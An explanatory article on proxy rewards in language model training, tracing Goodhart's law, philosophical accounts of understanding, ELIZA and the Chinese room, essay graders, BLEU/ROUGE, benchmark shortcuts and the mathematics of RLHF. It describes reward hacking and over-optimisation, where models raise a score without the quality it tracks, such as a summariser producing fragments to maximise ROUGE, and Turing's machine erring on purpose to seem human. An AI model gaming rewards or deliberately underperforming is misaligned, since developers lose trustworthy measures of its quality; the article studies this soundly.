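# Reward proxies in language model training and the difficulty of measuring understanding

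## Rewards, stand-in measures and what it is to understand something

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It gets its abilities from training, the last part of which usually works by reward: the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People want answers that are true, helpful and based on a grasp of the subject, but these qualities can't be measured directly. Developers therefore use a substitute score, called a *proxy reward*, such as a predicted human preference, a user's vote or the result of an automatic check. Machine learning research on how well proxy rewards track these qualities draws on two older subjects, the study of how school tests and other measures perform under pressure and the philosophy of understanding.

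### How a language model is made

Developers begin with a network whose internal numbers, called parameters, are random. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first stage, *pretraining*, in which developers feed the network a very large body of text. The network has to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given "the lake froze from the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the text continues with "top", training shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made "top" more probable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, an openly documented model. A middle stage on more specialised text used 150 billion, and all later training used 45 billion, less than one per cent of the pretraining total.

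Pretraining yields a *base model*, which only continues text. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. The introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that it also reproduces the patterns of that text indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse. The next stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to imitate those responses.

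Imitation has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that good example answers are expensive to write, and that for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. That is a large part of the case for the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. (The order varies a little: the developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025) puts a round of preference tuning between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.)

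In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule for producing answers. The policy draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so four attempts at the same question give four different answers. Suppose they score 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. One common version of the method compares each score with the average, 0.5, then makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the other three less probable. The procedure does not record why the first answer scored well. If it was both clearer and longer than the others, training encourages both clarity and length, and only the scores on later answers can separate the two.

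### Why the score is a stand-in, and Goodhart's law

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write *r\**(*x*, *y*) for the unobserved true worth of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) for the score that training uses. The score is misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from the true worth. People's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and no one has a formula for truthfulness, so *r̃* comes instead from human comparisons, a model acting as judge, or a program that checks the answer.

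Each of these sources reduces many qualities to one number, so different answers can get the same score. A flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument identical scores. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct derivation. Wang and colleagues base a general explanation of *reward hacking* on this loss of information. Reward hacking means raising the reward without delivering the quality it was meant to track. They call the explanation a hypothesis, and its larger claims, such as that these failures are inevitable, go further than the point that scores lose information.

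The general principle, Goodhart's law, is older than language models and is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. A University of Cambridge page on its history traces the law to monetary economics, where financial institutions could easily devise new kinds of asset. If a regulator controlled one kind, business would move to another. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, gives it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

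School tests are a familiar example. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor American city district that published its schools' results. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the study, and the typical school scored 4.25 in mathematics, where the national midpoint was 3.7. In 1987 the district switched to a similar test, Test B, and the typical score dropped to 3.7. By 1990 it had risen to 4.3. The researchers then gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the typical school scored 3.83.

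To check whether the children had not tried on a test without stakes, Koretz and colleagues gave some pupils a parallel version of Test B, also without stakes. The results came within one school month of the official ones. The make-up of the schools had also hardly changed on average. The reading results were less clear, because scores on Test B barely recovered after the switch, yet scores on Test C still fell. The most likely explanation is that preparation for Test C had inflated the 1986 scores too, and that this advantage faded once teachers had no reason to prepare pupils for it. In that case, neither 4.25 nor 4.3 is an undistorted measure of what the children could do, and 3.83 is just a score from another test. Whether a test measures what it is named after is the problem of *construct validity*, which is discussed later.

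A small calculation in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the same problem in a model. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer's score is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent an irrelevant trait, on which the third answer is outstanding.

| Answer | Share of outputs before training | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
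| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the untrained policy's output, the score looks like an excellent measure of acceptability. The correlation between them is about 0.88, because the third answer hardly ever appears. But the third answer has the highest score, so a policy that only maximises the score will always give it. Under the usual idealisation, where training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, average acceptability first rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as the first answer displaces the second. It then falls towards 0.4 as the third answer takes over. The average score rises throughout. This is *over-optimisation*, and a developer who watched only the score would not see that acceptability had begun to fall.

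### What understanding is taken to be

A person can know a single fact in isolation. Someone who looks out of the window knows that it is raining, but may not know why, or what rain is. Understanding seems to need more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot while understanding very little. Someone who understands a lot while knowing very little is much harder to imagine.

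Many epistemologists hold that understanding requires a grasp of how the facts fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out several versions of this view. In one of the most influential, a person grasps *dependence relations*, meaning what causes what or, more broadly, what would change if something else did. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how altering one part will affect the rest. Stephen Grimm, a philosopher who defends this version, compares the mechanic's kind of grasp to a map whose values can change. A person must be able to change a value and follow the consequences, not just agree that the map is accurate. By contrast, a child who hears from a parent that faulty wiring burned the house down has a true belief about the cause but, as Wei (2026) observes in *Better Understanding, Understanding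 Better*, may be unable to explain the mechanism at all. Understanding also comes in degrees. In a classroom, a child's story about gravity may count as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but the same story may fall short in an astrophysics seminar.

Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), turned the idea into a list of abilities. Let *p* be some fact and *q* the reason for it. A person who understands why *p* can, in suitable circumstances and at least to some extent:

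- follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
- explain why *p* in their own words;
- infer *p*, or that *p* is probable, from *q*;
- draw the right conclusion, *p′*, when the premise changes to a similar one, *q′*;
- pick out *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
- pick out *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*.

Hills calls this *cognitive control*. Someone can accept on another's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the needy, and still have only a dim sense of how that duty makes giving right. Emily Sullivan disputes that the abilities are special, because ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, a person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa thinks the abilities involved are those of normal scientific practice, where people test explanations and discard the bad ones. The dispute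 is about whether understanding is more than knowledge. Neither critic denies that people who understand have abilities, so the list can still be used as a set of signs.

Wilkenfeld (2019) offers a rival account in *Understanding as Compression*, in which one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. He describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. A trained logician has not memorised the proof but can rebuild it from the rules of the system and a sense of how such proofs go.

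Hills's abilities mostly follow from this, because constructing an explanation is part of what people do when they unpack a compact representation. The two accounts differ on how the abilities come about. Someone might be able to correct any mistake in a proof by following a memorised procedure longer than the proof. Wilkenfeld raises that case against his own earlier theory, which defined understanding by what a person can do with a representation, and it seems to apply to any list of abilities. He also defines understanding without mentioning causes. He argues that knowing the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand set off the First World War helps a person understand the assassination, even though the war was its effect, because the person can infer that the victim was important and the killers were probably foreign. He restricts the account to people, though, and allows that a computer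 might compress a proof in ways that would give no person any understanding of it.

### Why does a lake freeze from the top?

A fluent answer to why lakes freeze from the top is that water is densest at about 4 °C. As a lake cools in autumn, the chilled surface water sinks and warmer water replaces it, until the whole lake is at 4 °C. Below that temperature water becomes less dense again, so the coldest water stays on top and freezes there. The ice floats and insulates the water beneath. This answer is correct, but anyone with a good memory can recite it. Answering three further questions takes more than recall.

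If the lake were as salty as the sea, its water would keep getting denser as it cooled, all the way to its freezing point near −1.9 °C. The chilled surface water would keep sinking until the whole lake was close to freezing, so ice would form later. It would still form on top because ice floats. The 4 °C in the recited answer therefore explains why the surface of a freshwater lake freezes early, while the lightness of ice explains why the ice stays there.

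Benzene, for example, is densest when frozen. Its cold liquid and its crystals both sink, so a pond of it would fill with solid from the bottom up.

If something keeps the lake stirred, the coldest water can no longer stay on top, so the whole lake has to cool to about 0 °C before ice can last. The first crystals then drift through the water and gather at the surface wherever the stirring weakens.

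These answers use Hills's fourth ability, drawing the right conclusion from a changed premise. They also fit Wilkenfeld's account, because all four follow from a few facts: heat leaves through the surface, lighter things float on denser ones, and each substance has its own density at each temperature. A person relying on recall needs a separate passage for each answer, but a large enough memory may hold all those passages. Oceanography textbooks cover the salt-water case, so it very probably appears in the pretraining data of a model trained on trillions of tokens. A right answer to a follow-up is therefore better evidence of understanding the less often people have written that follow-up down. The next section discusses the philosopher Ned Block's extreme version of this idea, an imaginary machine that stores every reply.

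An answer can be correct, please people and rest on understanding, and it can have any two of these properties without the third. A physicist who replies "density maximum at 4 °C, and ice floats" is right and understands why, but people may well prefer a warmer, longer reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accurate explanations can leave people unmoved, while poor ones, including conspiracy theories, can give them a rich sense of having understood. A lake scientist who predicts the date of the first ice from a depth that the questioner misreported can reason soundly and please the questioner but get the date wrong. The recited answer about the lake is correct and pleasant to read, but it comes only from recall. Someone who worked it out from the densities might write the same words, and a reward computed from the words alone would give both answers the same score.

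## Judging machines by the text they produce, 1950 to 2019

### Turing's test and ELIZA

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, proposed judging machines by questioning them. A recited answer may use the same words as a reasoned one, but an examiner can always ask another question to help tell them apart. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then gave the man's part to a computer and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification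 after five minutes of questions.

Turing pointed out that teachers already play a version of this game in oral examinations, to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the pupil replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the pupil objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the pupil answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Hills's list of abilities calls for replies like these, because the pupil has to draw a new conclusion each time the premise changes. If a machine could keep this up, Turing doubted that anyone would dismiss it as a simple trick, like a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

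Turing offered the imitation game as a clearer question to replace "Can machines think?", and he did not try to prove that a machine that wins the game thinks. The game measures how closely a machine's answers resemble a person's, not whether they are right. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he says later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose because perfect accuracy would give it away. Training a machine to win would therefore mean training it to answer slowly and sometimes falsely.

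By 1966 a very simple program called ELIZA was giving people the impression that it understood them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program and explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (1966), partly in the hope of dispelling that impression. The program searches a typed sentence for keywords and applies a rule attached to one of them. Given "It seems that you hate me", it can apply a template that splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It drops the first part, turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", puts a stock phrase in front, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". Any other words could replace "hate", because the program copies them without processing them.

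A few refinements made the replies less mechanical. Weizenbaum ranked the keywords. He put "everybody" above "I" because people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so the program answers "I know everybody laughed at me" with "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program rotates its stock phrases to avoid repeating itself. If a sentence has no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or brings back an earlier remark that contained the word "my". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

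Weizenbaum's best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, a role that does much to make the program convincing. A therapist who hears about a long boat ride can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant, since the patient assumes the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum saw that the user supplies the background knowledge and insight that the program appears to have. Some of his subjects were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a human. According to a story retold by the philosopher Ned Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the machine in private.

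Weizenbaum's standard for understanding was that a listener should draw valid conclusions from what it hears, which is stricter than being able to continue a conversation. For example, if a user says that he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, the program should infer that he may be widowed or divorced. ELIZA couldn't do this because it threw away nearly everything the user typed. Its success is therefore evidence against using a friendly chat to test understanding, but much weaker evidence against Turing's oral examination. Block notes that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

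### The Chinese room and the stored-reply machine

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a machine might pass the hardest questioning and still understand nothing. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say, because its programmers had given it general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

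Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which symbols to send back. He does not know that the first batch is background information, the second is a story and the third is a list of questions about it. He gets so good at following the rules, and the rules become so good, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Yet he recognises the symbols only by their shapes and understands none of the stories. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

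The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* covers six replies. The systems reply holds that the man in the room is only one component, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

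Critics can resist that last step, because a part of a person may do things that the person can't. The visual system, for example, works out distances in people who have never learned geometry. Searle replies that a comparison with the man's English shows what is missing. The part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. In his view, defenders of the systems reply assume that right answers are enough for understanding, which is the point in dispute. But Searle also assumes that the Chinese part knows nothing more, without describing the rule book it uses. Rules good enough to answer any question about any story might have to keep track of who ordered what and what would have happened otherwise, which some people would call understanding the story.

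Searle's Chinese room thought experiment shows that perfect answers don't prove that the person who hands them over understands them. To conclude more broadly that no program is ever enough for understanding, he also needs the premise that following rules about the shapes of symbols can never amount to grasping their meaning.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that a machine could reply sensibly to anything for an hour and still have "the intelligence of a toaster". People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. He imagines a very large team of programmers writing out all those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and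 prints the second line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. If the machine makes a clever pun, Block gives the credit to the programmer who thought of it.

Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity but, if Block is right, no intelligence, so intelligence must also depend on how the replies are produced. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knew the man's method would call him a brilliant player, even though he makes brilliant moves.

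The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that if there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the machine has to store 10^1500 conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He answers the complaint that the machine works only for a test of fixed length by saying that people have a limit too, since nobody could keep going for five hundred years. He accepts that people could probably go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or died, but says that describing such an idealised person means talking about internal mechanisms, which his opponents wanted to avoid. He gives the same answer to critics who would add to the definition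 of intelligence that the replies must not depend on an exponentially growing search.

The argument is strong against defining intelligence by replies alone, but much weaker as a reason to distrust actual machines. A modern pretraining set contains several trillion tokens, a tiny number compared with 10^1500, so a system of any feasible size that replies sensibly throughout a long and unpredictable conversation can't be looking up whole conversations. Block suggests a more practical design that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's and only has to do as well as people who get bored and stop listening. Such a mixture of memory and tricks is a more realistic worry, and unusual questions are a good way to expose it. Still, a system that answers them well may be using some other method that nobody would call understanding.

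### Essay graders

In the tests described so far, a person judged the text. In 1966, the same year as the ELIZA paper, the educational psychologist Ellis Page described a program that graded school essays. It couldn't assess style or argument. Page called the qualities he wanted to measure "trins", from "intrinsic", and the things a computer could count in their place "proxes", from "approximations". The proxes included essay length, average word length and the number of commas. Page took essays that teachers had graded and used a standard statistical fit to find the weights for the proxes that best reproduced the teachers' grades. If essays with long words tended to get high marks, word length received a positive weight. The program then used the same weights to grade new essays.

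Later commercial grading programs also measured grammatical errors, rare vocabulary and signs of organisation, but many of their measures were still of this type. In 2012 Mark Shermis of the University of Akron compared nine automated systems on more than 16,000 school essays and concluded that they could score about as reliably as human graders. But the pupils had mostly written for human readers. Better writers usually have more to say and know more words, so length and vocabulary are good guides to quality in ordinary essays. They may be very poor guides when a writer deliberately tries to increase them, as the calculation with three answers showed for a policy.

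Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, tested e-rater, an automated essay grader from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). As the *New York Times* reported in 2012, he padded an essay to 716 words with more than a dozen nonsensical sentences, and it received the top score of 6. A well-argued essay of 567 words received a 5. False statements did not lower scores either, and ETS replied that e-rater was not a fact checker.

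Two years later Perelman and a group of students at MIT and Harvard wrote BABEL (Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator), a program that takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words and linking phrases. When Perelman demonstrated it to the *Chronicle of Higher Education* with the keyword "privacy", the essay included the sentence "Humankind will always subjugate privateness." Another commercial grader gave the essay 5.4 out of 6.

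BABEL showed that an essay didn't need to mean anything to get a high score, even though the scores closely matched human grades on ordinary essays. It doesn't prove that students were passing examinations with nonsense, because in the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, a person also read each essay. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service later developed a filter that flags BABEL essays, but the filter doesn't change the weights on length and vocabulary, which another generator could still exploit.

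### BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers working on translation and summarisation also needed a cheap way to grade output. They usually compared a machine's output with a *reference*, a version written by a person, and counted the words and phrases the two shared. BLEU, which a team at IBM introduced for translation in 2002, measures how much of the output appears in the reference. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced for summaries in 2004, was designed mainly to measure how much of the reference appears in the output, though researchers often measure the overlap in both directions and report an average.

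Suppose the reference translation of a foreign sentence is "the lake froze before the river did". One system produces "the river froze before the lake did", which reverses the meaning. Another produces "the river froze after the lake", which is correct.

| Found in the reference | "the river froze before the lake did" (wrong) | "the river froze after the lake" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, out of 7 | 7 | 5 |
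| Runs of two words, out of 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Runs of three words, out of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs of four words, out of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs together, out of 22 | 12 | 7 |
| Longest series of words in the same order, gaps allowed, out of 7 | 5 | 3 |

The first two rows give the recall versions of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, and the last gives that of ROUGE-L. The wrong translation scores higher on all three. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the output's word runs that also appear in the reference. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Neither translation shares a run of four words with the reference, so both get a BLEU of zero. This hardly matters on a full test set, because BLEU pools the counts from thousands of sentences.

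These scores are useful for comparing systems that differ a lot in quality, because a system that garbles most sentences will share fewer phrases with the references than one that translates them well. As with the essay graders, though, agreement with human ratings on ordinary output doesn't show what will happen when a system is trained on the score.

### Training on the overlap score

By 2016 researchers were training models directly on overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. Ordinary next-token training doesn't use these scores, and the usual training methods can't optimize them directly because an overlap count gives no indication of how a small change to a parameter would affect it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each finished output.

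In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tried this on the network that was to replace Google's phrase-based translator. Since BLEU works badly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU. It is the number of runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, divided by the total number of such runs in the longer of the two. In the example above, the wrong translation gets 12/22, or 0.55, and the right one gets 7/22, or 0.32. The researchers compared each translation's score with the average of 15 samples, and kept a small amount of next-token training to make learning more stable.

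Reinforcement learning raised the English to French score as intended, from a BLEU of 40.35 to 41.16 for a combination of eight models. The researchers then asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. The average rating was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after.

Wu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. The older phrase-based system provides a rough check. It had a BLEU of 37.0 and a human rating of 3.87, so with the move to the new network, the rating rose by about 0.18 for each point of BLEU. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14, but the rating didn't rise. However, the two changes are very different in kind, and an effect of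 0.14 is hard to detect with 500 sentences. The experiment shows no visible benefit from the higher score, but it gives no sign that training on the score made translations worse. The lack of visible benefit was enough for Google's researchers to leave reinforcement learning out of their tests on the company's much larger production data.

A summariser from the software company Salesforce failed much more seriously. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They trained one version on next-token prediction alone, then made two more by continuing its training, one with ROUGE-L as the only reward and one with a mixture of both objectives. For 100 articles, five people who did not know which model had produced each summary rated it from 1 to 10 for how well it read and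 how well it captured the important points.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE score was the hardest to read, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button begins normally, then breaks into fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00, while the next-token version's scored 41.58 and the mixed version's scored 44.00. Scattered words can still match words in the reference, and ROUGE doesn't penalize unfinished sentences. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

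Other researchers took the warning seriously. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) compares its system with the mixed version but omits the ROUGE-only version's scores because that version's summaries were hard to read.

Mixing the two objectives made the prose readable again, since next-token training keeps the output close to sentences that people write, but it did not make the summaries accurate. The mixed-objective summary of the same article reads smoothly but says that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The article is about Button missing a single race in Bahrain, and the eleven races come from a comparison between two other drivers. Readers want more from a summary than readability and relevance, and a rater could give high marks for both without noticing the error.

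BLEU can also fall when translations improve in an important respect. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) replaced BLEU with BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of translations, as the reward. For Japanese to English, BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. But in blind comparisons on three language pairs, people found that translations from the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning, though results for overall accuracy were mixed. A developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected these models without seeing that they left out less.

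### Benchmarks passed by shortcuts

An overlap score isn't meant to test comprehension. Researchers built other tests for that purpose, usually a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A model has to choose the right answer, so it can't get a good mark by sharing phrases with a reference, but it can still choose correctly without understanding the question.

One such benchmark, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, gives a system a claim and a reason, and the system must choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. For example, if the claim is that you should take an umbrella and the reason is that it is raining, the right choice is that it is bad to get wet. The wrong choice is that it is good to get wet, which would support the opposite conclusion. All but one of the systems in the original competition scored 60 per cent or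 less. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, later reached 77 per cent in its best run. People without training on the task averaged about 80 per cent.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were surprised by the result because many of the questions seemed to need knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied. They looked for words that predicted the right answer, and the strongest was "not". It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64 per cent of the questions, and choosing that statement was right in 61 per cent of those questions. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were weaker clues. The benchmark's writers presumably fell into habits when making up the alternatives, and a network trained on their examples can pick up such habits.

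To measure how much the clues contributed to BERT's score, Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason and gave it only the two statements. This left no argument to understand, but BERT's best score was still 71 per cent. Adding back the reason raised it to 75 per cent, and adding back the claim instead raised it to 73. They added these gains of four and two points to the 71 to account for the whole 77 per cent. That sum is only suggestive, since the gains might overlap and scores varied a good deal between runs.

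Their next experiment is more convincing. For every question, they added a copy with the opposite claim, so that the other statement became the right answer. In one original question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each statement is now right once and wrong once, so the word "not" no longer helps identify the right answer. Someone who follows the arguments should find the new version about as easy as the old one. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent, and its median was 50, the same as guessing.

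Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which is a fair reading for this benchmark and this model. The training set had only 1,210 examples, full of easy clues, so BERT was unlikely to learn anything else from it. The result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better training data, and it doesn't settle the later dispute about the much larger models that followed from 2020 on.

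In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed what shortcuts a model might use and then wrote questions on which those shortcuts fail. The task was *natural language inference*, deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. That shortcut would also wrongly answer yes if the second sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

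MNLI, a standard training set for the task, did little to discourage the shortcut. The rule about shared words gives the right answer in 2,158 MNLI examples and the wrong answer in only 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

The new test, HANS, covers three such rules. The most general is the one about shared words. Another is that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply "The actor danced". The narrowest is that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 examples for each rule from simple templates, half supporting the rule and half contradicting it. They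 chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the grammatical patterns they needed. This makes it harder to blame the failures on odd sentences or unfamiliar verbs.

All four models tested, including BERT, scored well on MNLI's own test. On HANS they were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, most of their scores were below 10 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Scores so far below chance mean that the models were consistently applying something like the rule. BERT did better on some sentences, scoring 39 per cent on those like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply that the actor saw the doctor. But it never recognised that a sentence like "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge".

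BERT probably had the necessary grammar, since other research had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some way of telling a subject from an object. But the shortcut was nearly always right in training, so using that ability would have improved BERT's performance there very little. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the errors. This supports the view that much of the fault lay in the training data. However, training on such examples weakens HANS as a test, because the model may then answer correctly either by using grammar or by having learned which templates are exceptions to the shortcut.

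## Reward models learned from human comparisons, 2019 to 2026

Around 2019 researchers began to replace overlap scores such as ROUGE with a *reward model*, a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested how often each measure agreed with people paid to compare summaries of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from models trained by imitation, ROUGE agreed with these raters about 57 per cent of the time. On summaries from better models, its agreement fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance level, while the reward models still agreed with the raters 62 per cent of the time.

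Stiennon and colleagues also swapped the participants' roles in summaries, like those of the river and the lake in the translation example. The larger reward model scored the original above the altered version 97 per cent of the time.

### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) begins when developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a rater to pick the best. They ask for a choice because people find it hard to score answers consistently on a fine scale, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

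The developers then fit the reward model. They take a language model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in one that outputs a single number, the score *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is modelled as the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The adjustment is larger when a rater picks an answer to which the formula gave 27 per cent than when it gave 73 per cent.

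The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons can't determine the scores themselves, as Liu and colleagues point out. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged. A high score therefore means only that an answer is predicted to beat other answers to the same prompt, which may all be bad. The scores also don't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the raters strongly want a blunt reply and half strongly want a gentle one, the two replies get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared.

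In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the full reward is

*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy in training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy gives some answer one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it one time in ten. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so with λ = 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the answers that the trained policy gives is the *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the trained policy comes to favour answers that the starting one rarely gave.

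Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model learned from. The best possible policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The earlier three-answer example used the same idealisation, and weakening the penalty there would have the same effect as training for longer.

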